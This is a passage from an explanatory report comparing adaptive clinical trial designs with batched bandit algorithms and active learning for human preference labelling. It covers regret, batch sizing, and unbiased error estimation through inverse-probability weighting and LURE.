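The ethical argument for adapting a trial is that patients should benefit from what researchers have already learned in it. Fewer people get the worse treatment, and patients may be more willing to join. Adapting a trial with many drugs also has a scientific benefit, because researchers can assign patients to drugs they still need to study instead of drugs that have already done badly. In 1933, William Thompson proposed assigning patients to each treatment in proportion to the probability that it is the best, and the Thompson sampling methods in the language-model studies build on his idea.

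The statistical cost is easiest to see with two treatments. If outcomes vary equally in both groups, the variance of the estimated difference is proportional to

1/n₁ + 1/n₂

where n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes. With 100 patients split evenly, this is 0.04. With an 80:20 split it is 0.0625, and matching the precision of the even split takes 156 patients. About 31 of them get the worse treatment, compared with 50 in the even trial.

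Whether the uneven split is better for patients depends on what happens outside the trial. Suppose the better treatment fails 40% of the time and the worse one 60%. The 80:20 trial would have about 69 failures among its 156 patients. The even trial would have 50 failures among 100 patients. If the next 56 patients then got the better treatment, there would be about 22 more failures, for a total of about 72. The uneven split prevents only about three or four failures, and it delays the answer for everyone else. A real adaptive trial also has to start near an even split, and it may drift towards the worse treatment by chance.

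Changes over time are a more serious problem. Suppose a trial compares two equally good treatments. The first 100 patients are split evenly, and 40% recover on either treatment. The next 100 are healthier, so 60% recover on either treatment, but 80 of them get the new one. Across all 200 patients, 52% recover on the new treatment and 46% on the old one. The difference comes entirely from when the patients enrolled.

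Comparing patients only with others from the same period removes this bias. The FDA's E20 draft suggests changing the allocation at only one or a few looks and combining the results from each stage with weights fixed in advance. It warns that some other corrections can give an adaptive trial less power than an ordinary one. It also discourages rules with no randomness, such as giving the next patient the same treatment after every success, because doctors could predict the next assignment and choose whom to enrol.

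On this evidence, adaptive randomization makes the most sense when a trial screens several drugs and keeps a reasonably large control group, as I-SPY 2 does. For a final comparison of two treatments, an even split with planned looks gives patients some of the same protection and produces clearer results.

### When outcomes arrive too late to use

All of these designs depend on outcomes arriving while patients are still enrolling. Suppose the blood-pressure trial recruits 20 patients a week and measures each one after eight weeks. At any moment, up to 160 patients have enrolled but have no outcome yet. With O'Brien-Fleming thresholds, the second look would come after 316 patients had enrolled, and the third after all 390 had. The trial has only about a one-in-eight chance of stopping by the second look, so the looks would reduce enrollment by an average of about nine patients, compared with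 about 105 if outcomes were immediate.

For this reason, the FDA's E20 draft notes that adaptive designs may be a poor choice when enrolment is fast compared with the time needed to measure the outcome. Stopping recruitment early can still help when a trial is slow to recruit. CALGB 49907 compared two kinds of chemotherapy for older women with breast cancer and could have enrolled 1,800 patients. At the first look, planned for 600 patients, researchers predicted that following the existing patients for longer would probably settle the question, so they stopped enrolment at 633. The standard chemotherapy turned out to be better.

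Chick, Forster and Pertile (2017), in *A Bayesian Decision-Theoretic Model of Sequential Experimentation with Delayed Response*, work out when it is worth waiting for results before deciding how many more patients to recruit. Their model enrols patients in pairs, with one getting the new treatment and the other the standard one. Each pair gives a noisy measurement of the new treatment's net benefit:

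X = λ × (difference in health) − (difference in cost)

Here λ is the monetary value of one unit of health. W, the average of X over all patients, is unknown. The health system will treat P future patients, so choosing the new treatment is worth P × W, minus any fixed cost of switching. Each pair in the trial costs c. The best plan maximises the expected value of the final decision minus the cost of the trial.

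In the paper's made-up example, each pair costs 500 and the decision affects 20,000 patients. The prior for W has a standard deviation of 2,000 and is worth as much as data from 100 pairs. If the two treatments look equally good beforehand and all the pairs are recruited at once, a trial with u pairs has an expected decision value of

0.399 × 20,000 × 2,000 × √(u / (100 + u))

| Pairs | Value of a better decision | Cost of the trial | Net benefit |
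|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11.28 million | 0.05 million | 11.23 million |
| 500 | 14.57 million | 0.25 million | 14.32 million |
| 1,200 | 15.33 million | 0.60 million | 14.73 million |
| 2,000 | 15.57 million | 1.00 million | 14.57 million |

The first 100 pairs provide most of the value, and beyond about 1,200, further pairs aren't worth collecting. A sequential trial can improve on a fixed sample size by stopping sooner when the results are clear and continuing when they aren't.

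In the example, outcomes take a year to arrive and the trial recruits 1,000 pairs a year, so investigators must spend 500,000 on 1,000 pairs before they can act on the first result. This creates three regions, depending on how much better or worse the new treatment looks before the trial.

If the new treatment's expected benefit is 5,000 per patient, it is so likely to be better that a trial would almost never change the decision, and the health system should adopt it without a trial. If the expected benefit is −5,000, the health system should keep the standard treatment, again without a trial.

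At an expected benefit of 3,500, some doubt remains, but not enough to justify recruiting 1,000 pairs. Under the model, the best plan is to recruit a fixed sample of about 400 pairs, stop recruiting before any results arrive, and wait a year for the outcomes.

If the expected benefit is close to zero, the trial should be sequential. Investigators recruit through the whole first year, then update their estimate of the benefit as each result arrives and stop recruiting when the estimate crosses a boundary. They wait for the remaining results from patients already recruited before choosing a treatment.

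When Chick and colleagues halved the delay to 500 pairs, the fixed-sample region disappeared. The first results now arrived after 250,000 of spending, so any trial worth starting was worth continuing until then.

The delay is measured in pairs, so it depends on how fast patients are recruited as well as how long each outcome takes. The paper's real example is SIRIUS, a trial of drug-coated stents (small tubes that hold arteries open). It recruited 1,058 patients, or 529 pairs, in seven months and followed them for a year. Recruitment finished five months before the first one-year outcome, so the trial had no opportunity to adapt.

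At that speed, a trial would recruit 907 pairs during the one-year wait for its first outcome. Chick and colleagues assume each pair costs $200, so a sequential trial would spend about $181,000 before its first one-year outcome, compared with $106,000 for all the pairs in SIRIUS. Recruiting half as fast would reduce the 907 pairs to about 454 but make the trial longer. Using an outcome measured at 90 days would reduce them to about 224, provided the earlier outcome was a good guide to the later one. In the stent model, sequential recruitment is best for a wide range of prior expectations.

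The model's plan balances accuracy against cost, so it doesn't minimize wrong decisions. In the made-up example, always recruiting 2,000 pairs picked the better treatment slightly more often, but the extra accuracy wasn't worth the cost. Sokolova and colleagues found a starker tradeoff in simulations of trials with yes-or-no outcomes. Their optimal design used an average of 14 to 26 patients per group, compared with 42 to 100 for the alternatives, but was much less likely to detect a treatment that worked. Both results depend on the costs assigned to mistakes and patients, and regulators may not accept the costs a company chooses.

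### Where the guidance stands

Neither of the two main guidelines was final as of the latest dates on the agencies' pages. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which brings together regulators and drug companies, endorsed the draft of E20 in June 2025. The FDA published it for comment that September and still listed it as a draft, "Not for implementation", in May 2026. In August 2026, the European Medicines Agency was still asking for examples of Bayesian methods on its page *ICH E20 adaptive designs for clinical trials*. The ICH's next assembly after June 2026 was due on 17 and 18 November.

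Under E20, companies should justify choosing an adaptive design and compare it with simpler ones. Drug companies and European industry groups generally praised the guideline but objected that the justification and comparison mean more work than a conventional trial requires (Eglovitch, 2026, *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline*). The extra work is partly justified. According to E20, changing the sample size in response to the estimated effect can more than double the false-positive rate if the analysis ignores the change.

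The FDA issued its Bayesian guideline as a draft in January 2026, and the FDA's page the following month also marked it as not for implementation. The draft describes a typical success rule as

Pr(d > a) > c

where d is the size of the treatment's effect, a is the smallest effect that counts as a benefit, and c is the required probability. A company can set c to keep false positives below the usual 2.5%, which the FDA considers suitable when Bayesian methods serve mainly to run a complex adaptive trial. If the prior accurately reflects earlier evidence, the company can instead argue that the remaining chance of an ineffective drug is small enough. The draft also allows rules that minimise the expected loss from approving a bad drug or rejecting a good one, which is close to the approach Chick and colleagues take. In all three cases, a trial with interim looks needs a success rule for each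 look.

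## How many rounds of adaptation are enough

A clinical trial usually has only a few interim looks at the data, and a labelling project may have time for only a few rounds. Statisticians have worked out how much is lost by adapting a few times instead of after every answer. In the simplest problems, the loss is small if the batches are the right size.

### Choosing between two treatments

A bandit problem is a series of choices between options whose average results are unknown. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", a nickname for a slot machine. A gambler has to spend money to find out which machine pays best, and a doctor with two treatments has to try them on patients to find out which works better.

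Regret is the cost of not knowing the best option from the start. With two treatments,

regret = Δ × expected number of people who get the worse treatment

where Δ is the gap between their average results. If one treatment cures 60% of people, the other cures 50%, and 3,000 people get the worse one, the regret is 300 cures.

Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues (2016), in *Batched Bandit Problems*, studied policies that can use results only between batches, with clinical trials as their main motive. Their explore-then-commit policy for treating T people in M batches works like this:

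1. Fix the size of every batch in advance.
2. Split the first batch evenly between the treatments.
3. When the outcomes arrive, test whether one treatment is clearly better. If so, give it to everyone else.
4. If not, split the next batch evenly and test again.
5. If there is still no clear winner before the last batch, give everyone in it the treatment with the higher average so far.

The test in step 3 resembles a stopping boundary at an interim analysis, but its purpose is to limit regret. Weak evidence is enough in step 5 because outcomes from the last batch arrive too late to change anyone's treatment. The T people can include patients treated after the trial ends, so a conventional trial followed by general use of the winning treatment counts as two batches.

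### What each extra batch gains

With two batches, the policy has to balance two risks. The calculations here ignore constants and logarithms. After a first batch of t people, chance differences between the two averages are about 1/√t, so the policy can reliably detect only larger gaps between the treatments. If the gap is close to 1, the loss during the first batch can be as large as about t. If the gap is about 1/√t, the policy may choose the wrong treatment for nearly all T people, for a total loss of about T/√t.

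A larger first batch increases the regret during that batch and reduces the regret afterwards. The worst-case regret is smallest when the two are equal, which happens at t = T^(2/3). For a million people, the first batch should contain 10,000, and the worst-case regret is also about 10,000.

With three batches, the first can be smaller because a second analysis can catch what the first one misses. Balancing the costs for M batches gives a worst-case regret of about

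T^(1/(2 − 2^(1−M)))

Perchet and colleagues also proved that no policy with M batches can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors. The table applies the rate to a million people.

| Batches | People treated before each analysis | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 2,700; 139,000 | 2,700 |
| 4 | 1,600; 63,000; 398,000 | 1,600 |
| 5 | 1,250; 44,000; 263,000; 640,000 | 1,250 |
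| Unlimited | After every person | 1,000 |

With a single batch split evenly, regret could reach 500,000, so the first analysis brings by far the largest gain. Going from two batches to three reduces regret by another 7,300, and going from four to five reduces it by only about 350.

The gains shrink this quickly because of the exponent on T in the regret. Unlimited adaptation gives a regret of √T, or T^(1/2), and M batches add 1/(2(2^M − 1)) to that exponent. The addition is 1/6 for two batches, 1/14 for three, 1/30 for four and 1/62 for five, so it roughly halves each time. Once 2^M is about as large as the natural logarithm of T, the addition multiplies regret by less than two. That happens when M is about log₂(log T), which is 3.8 for a million people and 4.8 for a million million. Theorists therefore say that "log log T" batches are enough, and squaring the number of people requires only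 one more batch.

These figures show how regret scales but don't forecast the regret in a real trial. Including the logarithms raises the regret for three, four and five batches to about 3,900, 2,700 and 2,300. The original proof also assumes a very large T, which for two batches means at least about 13 billion people. *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* (Gao, Han and colleagues, 2019) later proved the same rate for any T, but with unspecified logarithmic factors, and extended it to K options, which multiplies regret by √K. Going from two options to ten therefore a little more than doubles regret.

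Simulations give a better idea of performance at realistic sizes. Perchet and colleagues compared their five-batch policy with UCB2, an older algorithm that favours the option whose average could plausibly be highest, using a gap of 0.1 between the two options. With normally distributed outcomes and 10,000 to 40,000 people, the five-batch policy had lower regret, although UCB2 used roughly 50 batches. UCB2 generally did better in other settings, except when outcomes included many extreme values. But UCB2 would be impractical for most trials. For a study that measured infections six months after treatment, they calculated that UCB2 could take 28 years and their own batch sizes 1.5 years.

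The sizes of the batches matter as much as their number. Suppose one treatment always works and the other never does. Five equal batches of 200,000 would give the useless treatment to 100,000 people before the first analysis, compared with 625 under the five-batch schedule in the table.

### Comparisons need more rounds

The worst-case rate allows as much regret on easy problems as on hard ones. If the gap is 0.5, a learner with unlimited adaptation would incur a regret of only about 25, while the five-batch schedule incurs over 300 in its first batch alone. Doing nearly as well as possible for every gap takes more rounds, and the standard results for comparisons use this stricter goal.

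In a dueling bandit problem, the learner picks two options at a time and sees only which one wins. *Batched Dueling Bandits* (Agarwal, Ghuge and Nagarajan, 2022) studies this problem with a limited number of rounds, B. The motivating examples are search engines and recommendation systems, where updating after every click may be impractical.

Regret now depends on both options in the pair. If the best option would beat A 70% of the time and B 60% of the time, its margins over an even chance are 0.2 and 0.1. Comparing A with B adds the average of these margins, 0.15, to the regret. A comparison adds no regret only when it pairs the best option with itself, which gives the learner no information.

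Their simplest algorithm compares every pair of remaining options the same number of times, drops any option that has clearly lost to another, and repeats. The number of comparisons per pair grows by a factor of T^(1/B) each round, and the regret bound contains the same factor.

| Rounds (B) | T^(1/B) for a million comparisons |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 100 |
| 4 | 32 |
| 6 | 10 |
| 14 | 2.7 |

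The factor measures how far the learner can overshoot the number of comparisons it needs. With three rounds, it compares each pair 100 times in the first round and 10,000 times in the second. If 150 comparisons would be enough to eliminate an option, the learner can't eliminate it after the first round and makes 10,000 more comparisons before it checks again. With six rounds, the first three use 10, 100 and 1,000 comparisons per pair, so the learner can eliminate the option after the third round, with about a tenth as many comparisons.

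Agarwal and colleagues proved that some dependence on T^(1/B) is unavoidable, even when the options have a consistent ranking. With about log T rounds, the factor is so small that the algorithms nearly match the best one-at-a-time methods. By this stricter standard, the learner needs around 14 rounds for a million comparisons instead of four or five, though the early rounds still bring most of the gain.

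Having many options is a separate problem, because 100 options make 4,950 pairs. If the options have a consistent ranking, the learner can pick about ten at random and compare the rest only with those, which takes about 1,000 pairs.

Real preferences can be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. *An Asymptotically Optimal Batched Algorithm for the Dueling Bandit Problem* (Agarwal, Ghuge and Nagarajan, 2022), a follow-up by the same researchers, assumes only that one option beats each of the others. Its algorithm uses the option that has clearly beaten the most rivals as a benchmark for eliminating the rest. On several real datasets, it did almost as well with about log T rounds as algorithms that updated after every comparison.

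### Planning a handful of rounds

Regret counts every poor option tried. This makes sense when the options are treatments given to patients, but an annotator who reads a bad answer loses only time. For most labelling projects, simple regret matters more, which is how far the option chosen at the end falls short of the best one. As in clinical trials, adjusting how much feedback each option gets is most useful when there are many options, because the learner can stop asking annotators about the poor ones.

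Che and Namkoong (2023), in *Adaptive Experimentation at Scale*, designed a method for choosing among many options in a few large rounds. They start from the fact that the average of a large batch is approximately normally distributed, even if individual results aren't. The learner can therefore describe its belief about each option with a mean and a variance. If n people try an option and individual results have variance s², then

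1 / new variance = 1 / old variance + n / s²

For example, suppose the learner's belief about an option has a variance of 1 and individual results have a variance of 100. Assigning 100 people to that option cuts the first variance to 0.5. Only the mean of the belief depends on their results, so the learner can simulate how its beliefs might change under different plans.

In principle, dynamic programming can find the best plan. It works backwards, first finding the best allocation in the last round for every belief the learner might hold by then, then the best allocation in the round before, and so on. But there are too many possible beliefs to do this exactly, so Che and Namkoong use a shortcut called Residual Horizon Optimization (RHO):

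1. Pretend that no more adaptation will be possible, and find the best fixed way to divide all the remaining samples.
2. Use that division for the next batch only.
3. Update the beliefs with the results, and go back to step 1.

RHO explores more when many samples remain. In an example with five options, it divided the final batch between the top two, but tried the other three much more when ten rounds were left. Under the normal approximation, its expected simple regret is guaranteed to be no higher than an even split's. This guarantee is useful with very few rounds, when an even split is hard to beat.

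Che and Namkoong tested ten methods in 640 simulated settings, and RHO did best in 493 of them. The table gives simple regret as a percentage of the regret from an even split, so lower is better. The first row has ten options and 100 people per round, and each other row changes one feature.

| Setting | Thompson sampling | RHO |
|---|---|---|
| Ten options, 100 people per round | 70% | 59% |
| 100 options | 73% | 56% |
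| Five times the variance in results | 89% | 79% |
| 10,000 people per round | 69% | 64% |

RHO's advantage over an even split shrinks when results are noisy. This matters for human comparisons, where a single answer is often close to random. The method also needs a reasonable prior, which a company that has run thousands of similar experiments can supply more easily than a new labelling project.

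### Should batches start small or large?

Perchet and colleagues' schedule starts with a small batch because mistakes are most harmful when the learner knows least. The Stanford ILIAD researchers whose robot asked ten questions at a time also suggested starting small, for a different reason. Their robot chose its first batch at random because it had no answers to learn from, so a smaller first batch would let it start choosing its questions sooner. Larger batches later would then reduce computing time per question.

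Adachi, Hayakawa and colleagues (2024) say in *Adaptive Batch Sizes for Active Learning* that larger batches are often preferable early on. They want to limit both the number of rounds and the total number of questions. In crowdsourced labelling, one of their examples, the batch size is the number of annotators working at once.

Adachi and colleagues' method fixes the acceptable error and lets the batch size vary. It starts with a map of how useful each possible question looks. If the map has four separate peaks, about four questions can cover them. If it has only two, extra questions would mostly repeat the same information. The algorithm looks for a small weighted set of questions that represents the whole map within the acceptable error. Early in a project, the learner is often uncertain about many different things, which would explain why larger batches work better then. The method can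 also adjust a batch when some questions are likely to fail, for instance because annotators find them unclear. Adachi and colleagues report that it outperformed 17 alternatives across 13 synthetic and real-world tasks.

The two recommendations differ mostly because they are based on different resources. If the numbers of questions and rounds are both fixed, there may be little reason to favour either. This is easy to check with the earlier compass example, in which each answer shows which side of a line the person's taste lies on. Suppose the learner can ask 12 questions in three rounds.

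| Batch sizes | Equal slices the answers can distinguish | Information |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 7 | 128 | 7.0 bits |
| 4, 4, 4 | 200 | 7.6 bits |
| 7, 3, 2 | 168 | 7.4 bits |

Equal batches do best here, and starting large beats starting small. But the example has no noise and no penalty for a badly chosen question. A project should start small if badly chosen early questions would do a lot of harm, but it can start large if it has many idle annotators and plenty of unrelated questions.

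Gao and colleagues asked whether a learner gains from setting batch sizes during the run rather than in advance. They found essentially no benefit for worst-case regret. However, their proof doesn't rule out an improvement by a factor of up to M², where M is the number of batches (25 times with five batches), and they couldn't determine whether any of it is achievable. The result doesn't contradict Adachi and colleagues, whose method has a different goal, accurate learning with few questions and rounds.

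### Changing conditions and many dimensions

All these theorems assume that the options stay the same. *Optimization-Driven Adaptive Experimentation* (Che, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when they don't, using 241 simulated settings based on 78 real experiments at the online fashion retailer ASOS. The effects of the tested changes varied a lot from day to day.

With ten rounds, adaptive algorithms often did worse than an even split because they favoured options that did well only at first. A version of Thompson sampling designed to find the best option beat the even split in 52% of settings, and RHO did so in 60.5%. In the settings where they did worse, their simple regret was on average 10.7% and 6.9% higher, respectively. Extra rounds can therefore make results worse if the algorithm relies too heavily on early answers.

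A language model's outputs change during training too, which is a reason to use more rounds than the bandit theorems suggest. The theorems were also designed for far fewer options than the number of responses a language model can write to a prompt, and a bound that grows with √K is useless at that scale. In practice, a reward model generalises, so an answer about one response is informative about similar ones. Theorems for rewards built from a fixed set of features account for this, but their bounds grow with the number of features, d.

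Schlaginhaufen and colleagues proved one such result for comparisons of trajectories. Their learner starts a new batch only when a measure of the information in its data has grown by a set factor. If that factor is two, and the remaining constants are about one, the number of batches is at most about

d × log₂(1 + T/d)

The limit is about 32 batches for a robot with four features and 1,000 comparisons, and about 4,400 for a reward with 1,000 features and 20,000 comparisons. Regret grows as d^(3/2) × √T, again ignoring constants and logarithms. The regret bound is uninformative until T exceeds d³, which is 64 comparisons for four features and a billion for 1,000 features.

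These are upper limits, and a real reward model may need far fewer rounds if only a few directions in its feature space matter. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues' experiments can't settle this because they used only simple robot control tasks with simulated preferences. The theorems also can't show whether Google DeepMind's test of chosen comparisons on a language model needed all 313 of its rounds. Finding out would require repeated runs with the same number of answers but different batch sizes.

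## Batch active learning and adaptive trials compared

The theory of batches applies to both labelling projects and clinical trials, because each uses early results to decide how to collect later ones. In practice, though, their costs and aims are very different.

| | Batch active learning | Adaptive trial |
|---|---|---|
| What the designers choose | Which outputs people compare | How many patients enrol, who they are and which treatment each one gets |
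| Cost of one observation | Roughly $0.50 to $16 for a human answer | $100 per patient in the stent-trial example, plus the risk to the patient |
| Cost of a round | Retraining the learner, and paying annotators while they wait | An independent analysis, and a stricter threshold for success |
| Delay before an answer arrives | Seconds or minutes | Weeks to years |
| What counts as success | A better model | A conclusion about the treatment's effect, with a known risk of error |
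| When to stop | When the budget runs out, or another answer would be worth less than it costs | When the results cross a planned boundary, or at the maximum number of patients |
| Who bears the cost of a poor choice | The developer, who pays for a useless answer, and later the model's users | Patients in the trial, and people treated afterwards |

### A conclusion or a better model

Most of these differences follow from what counts as success. Noy Klein, Hüyük and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Regulatory-Confirmed Adaptive Clinical Trials*, write the aim of a conventional trial as

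maximise P(trial declares success | treatment works)

subject to P(trial declares success | treatment doesn't work) ≤ ε

where ε is a small error rate such as 5%. A design that breaks this limit is unacceptable, however many patients it saves.

Active learning has no such limit, but *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) notes that exponential savings in labels are possible only in special cases. Developers don't have to justify each question if the final model works well, but they do have to show that it does. Because a claim about a model's accuracy is a conclusion drawn from data, like a trial's, they need something closer to a trial's discipline when they measure accuracy, even if they were relaxed about how they collected training answers.

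### What selection does to the data

*On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth, 2021) examines the bias that comes from measuring errors on the items a learner chose. Learners tend to choose hard items, so the measured error rate is usually too high.

Suppose a reward model predicts people's choices on 1,000 comparisons. It gets 40% wrong of the 200 it is uncertain about and 5% wrong of the 800 it is confident about. That makes 80 + 40 = 120 mistakes, so the true error rate is 12%. If the project labels only the uncertain comparisons, it will measure an error rate of about 40%.

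Now suppose the project labels 140 comparisons, 100 uncertain and 40 confident, chosen at random within each group. It should find about 40 mistakes in the uncertain group and 2 in the confident group, an error rate of 30% in the labelled sample. To correct for the uneven sampling, it divides each result by the comparison's chance of selection. An uncertain comparison had a 1 in 2 chance, so it counts as 2 comparisons. A confident one had a 1 in 20 chance, so it counts as 20.

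(40 × 2 + 2 × 20) / 1,000 = 120 / 1,000 = 12%

Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting. *Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference* (2026) uses the same correction when a project collects each label with a known probability.

Weighting can't correct the error estimate if a project labels only uncertain comparisons, because the confident ones had no chance of selection. If the project spent all 140 labels on the uncertain group, each label would stand for 200/140 comparisons, and the weighted error rate would be 8%, which is too low because it leaves out all 40 mistakes in the confident group.

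| Confident and uncertain comparisons labelled | Unweighted error rate | Weighted error rate | Standard error of the weighted rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 140 | 40% | 8% | Not useful, as the estimate is biased |
| 40 and 100 | 30% | 12% | 2.8 points |
| 112 and 28 (typical of random selection) | 12% | 12% | 2.5 points |
| 90 and 50 | 17.5% | 12% | 2.1 points |

Labelling mostly uncertain comparisons gives an estimate that is unbiased after weighting but slightly less precise than one from random selection. This is because each mistake found in the confident group moves the estimate by 2 percentage points, and only two such mistakes are expected. The last row uses Neyman allocation, which gives each group labels in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of its results. Random selection would need about 192 labels to match its precision. The best comparisons to label for improving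 a model can therefore be quite different from the best ones for measuring it.

Real learners often pick items one at a time, never pick the same one twice, and change the probabilities as they go. The estimator that Farquhar and colleagues recommend, LURE (levelled unbiased risk estimator), deals with this by giving the mth labelled item the weight

v = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1)

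N is the number of items in the pool, M is the total number of labels, and q is the probability with which the learner picked that item at that step. With 1,000 items and 140 labels, the first item gets a weight of 1 if the learner picked it at random. The weight is 0.57 if the item was twice as likely to be picked as it would be at random, and 1.86 if it was half as likely.

The method works only if every remaining question has some chance of being selected. Many learners always take the highest-scoring question, so the others have no chance. A simple fix is to pick a question at random some of the time, say one time in ten, and record the selection probabilities.

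Adaptive experiments on people need the same safeguard. Li and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *Semiparametric Efficiency in Sequential Experiments*, require every participant to have at least a minimum chance of getting each treatment. Randomized trials routinely record these chances, but labelling projects would have to start doing so.

### Should training use the weights too?

Researchers can also use the same weights in training, so that the model learns from something closer to the full pool. Farquhar and colleagues found that this helps simple models. In linear regression, where every point affects the whole line, the weights improved predictions on new data. But with neural networks that classified small images, weighted training did about as well as ordinary training or slightly worse.

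They attribute this to two biases that partly cancel. A flexible network fits its training items too closely, so its error is lower on them than on new items. Choosing hard items raises the training error again. Weighting removes the second bias but leaves the first. These networks had only about 80,000 weights, so the result may not carry over to a reward model with billions, but it is a good reason not to assume that weighting improves training. When the goal is only to measure a finished model, overfitting no longer matters, and Farquhar and colleagues expect weighting to usually be worthwhile.

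Researchers have been slow to deal with the problem. Farquhar and colleagues checked 15 highly cited papers on active learning with image networks and found that only two mentioned the bias, and neither corrected it. Five years later, *A Critical Examination of Active Learning Workflows in Materials Science* (2026) still describes it as "ill-addressed". According to that review, a model can do well on the configurations its learner selected but fail on unexplored materials.

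### When active measurement beats random testing

The later work mostly concerns active testing, or choosing the items used to evaluate a model. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) applied LURE to language models that classified text. A helper model, given only a few randomly chosen labelled examples, predicted where the tested model was likely to be wrong. This cut the estimation error by 32% on average compared with random testing, and the helper could be a tenth of the size of the tested model.

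One combination of helper, model and dataset did badly, which Berrada and colleagues traced to wrong labels in the dataset. This is a concern for human annotation because an item that the helper predicts will be easy has a small chance of selection and a large weight. One annotation mistake on such an item can distort the estimate.

A poor helper causes the same kind of trouble. On two image datasets, Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, found that random testing beat LURE, probably because the helper predicted the model's errors badly. Their own method also uses cheap AI labels for the whole pool. For each item that gets a true label, it replaces the loss (the size of the model's error) with

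loss − λ × (loss predicted from the AI label − average predicted loss)

The bracketed term averages to zero over the pool, so for a fixed λ the correction adds no bias even if the AI labels are poor. If the AI labels are good, the corrected losses vary less and the project needs fewer true labels. With suitable values of λ, this method beat both LURE and random testing on the image datasets. *Empirical Bayes Rebiasing* (2026) describes a similar approach by Zrnic and Candès, which starts from a model's predictions, then estimates and removes their bias using the purchased labels.

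In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that two versions of LURE failed to beat random testing for models that write free-form answers. They attribute this to the weights, which become very large when the helper is confident about an item that is hard for the tested model. Their alternative has the helper answer each question ten times and groups the questions by how much the answers differ in meaning. It then picks questions at random within each group, using an approximate form of Neyman allocation. This matched the precision of random testing with 22.9% fewer labels on average, close to the 27% saving in the worked example.

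A bad helper makes the grouped method less efficient but can't bias it, because selection within each group is still random. The grouped method is therefore the safer choice for a labelling project. All three tests used datasets that already had labels, so none measured how long people would take to judge the selected items.

### A random slice for evaluation

The simplest practice to borrow from trials is to set aside a random sample of everyday requests, have people judge the outputs, and never train on those judgments. Because the sample is random, the error rate can be estimated without weighting. Measuring a 12% error rate with a standard error of 1 percentage point takes about 1,060 labels, or $530 at $0.50 each. For a project that buys 20,000 comparisons, this adds about 5% to the labelling bill.

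Zhao and Jun did something similar. They reserved 1,000 prompts, separate from the pool of questions, and had each trained reward model pick the best of eight responses to each prompt. However, two other reward models, rather than people, judged the picks. Google's study of ad labelling shows what can go wrong without a separate slice, since its test ads came from the same selection process as its training ads.

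Random slices work badly for rare problems. If one output in 1,000 is dangerous, a random slice of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing none. Finding 50 dangerous outputs this way would take about 50,000 labels and cost $25,000. *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack* (2026) describes the same problem in searches for rare documents. Random sampling is the only unbiased way to find them, but it costs too much, so people start with examples found by a rule of thumb. The learner then looks for similar documents and may never select other kinds. For rare harms, a project could therefore combine a modest random slice with a larger sample of suspicious outputs, and weight the outputs to account for their different chances of selection.

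### Rules fixed in advance

A labelling project that repeatedly checks its model and stops once the accuracy looks good has the same problem as a trial with unplanned looks at its data. Suppose the target is 90% and the model's true accuracy stays at 88%. On a fresh random slice of 400 comparisons, the model has about a 12% chance of reaching the target by luck. Over five such checks, the chance of reaching it at least once is about 48%. The project could avoid this by deciding beforehand when to check and setting a higher threshold for the early checks, or by confirming the result on a new slice after it stops.

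Fixed batch sizes are already common. Zhao and Jun used batches of 50 questions, and Google DeepMind's test used 64. Most experiments also fix the total number of answers, which removes the temptation to stop when the results happen to look good. A commercial project with a flexible budget has a greater need for a written stopping rule.

There is less reason to fix the training batches in advance. Adachi and colleagues' method changes the batch size as it learns, which doesn't harm a later measurement on a separate random slice. Li and Simchi-Levi recommend updating an experiment only a few times because this makes it easier to audit and leaves time for delayed outcomes. People running a labelling project might want a similar audit trail if they have to defend their results to a regulator or a customer.

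### Checking that selection beats chance

A labelling project could use the futility rule from adaptive trials to decide whether to keep selecting questions actively. It would split the first few batches evenly between actively selected and random questions, train a reward model on each half, and test both models on the same random test set.

Suppose the slice has 1,000 comparisons and the two models disagree on 100 of them. If choosing questions improves accuracy by 2 percentage points, the model trained on chosen questions should be right on about 60 of the 100. The project could switch to random selection if that model is right on 50 or fewer. This rule would wrongly abandon a method with a 2-point advantage only about 3% of the time. It would drop one with no advantage 54% of the time, and later checks would catch more. The experiment wastes little data because the final model can train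 on both halves.

Researchers have made such comparisons after the fact. *Active Learning under Simulated Class Imbalance and Label Shift* (2026) tested several selection methods on image-labelling tasks. On two of its three datasets, two standard methods were never significantly worse than random selection, and they helped most when one class was rare in the unlabelled pool. A method designed to balance the classes was often significantly worse than random when the pool was more balanced. On the third dataset, active selection helped in early rounds when the rare class made up 5% or 10% of the pool, but the advantage disappeared by the last round. A project should therefore repeat the check instead of relying on the first result.

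None of these comparisons involved stopping a labelling project partway through, so a futility rule for selection remains a proposal. For active testing, Berrada and colleagues offer a related check that estimates the method's error from a single run. Its 95% intervals contained the true error 88% of the time, so the check is useful but slightly overconfident.

### Randomize First Augment Next

Trials could borrow the idea of seeking out the people who would be most informative. A conventional trial mainly asks whether a drug works on average, and it may enrol too few people from a small group to learn how they respond. Noy Klein and colleagues propose a two-stage design called Randomize First Augment Next (RFAN):

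1. The trial enrols patients at random from those eligible and assigns them to the two treatments at random.
2. After a planned switching point, a model trained on the results so far picks the patients whose outcomes would teach it most.
3. The test of whether the treatment works uses only patients from the random stage.
4. The rule for who should get the treatment uses everyone.

Since the adaptive stage can't affect the test, it can't raise the false-positive rate. The trial can switch at a fixed point or when the results cross an O'Brien-Fleming threshold.

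Noy Klein and colleagues tested the design on invented data and on simulations built from real patients' records. In the simulation for warfarin, a blood thinner, the model chose a low or high dose for each patient, and the score is the share of patients who would get the right dose. In the COVID-19 simulation, the score is the share who would survive. If a simulated trial fails its test, everyone gets the standard treatment, and the scores reflect this. The table gives results for one version of RFAN that switched halfway through.

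| Simulation | Design | Trials that passed the test | Average score | Score for the worst-off group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented data, 300 patients | Conventional | 100% | 3.09 | 0.55 |
| | RFAN | 100% | 3.17 | 1.24 |
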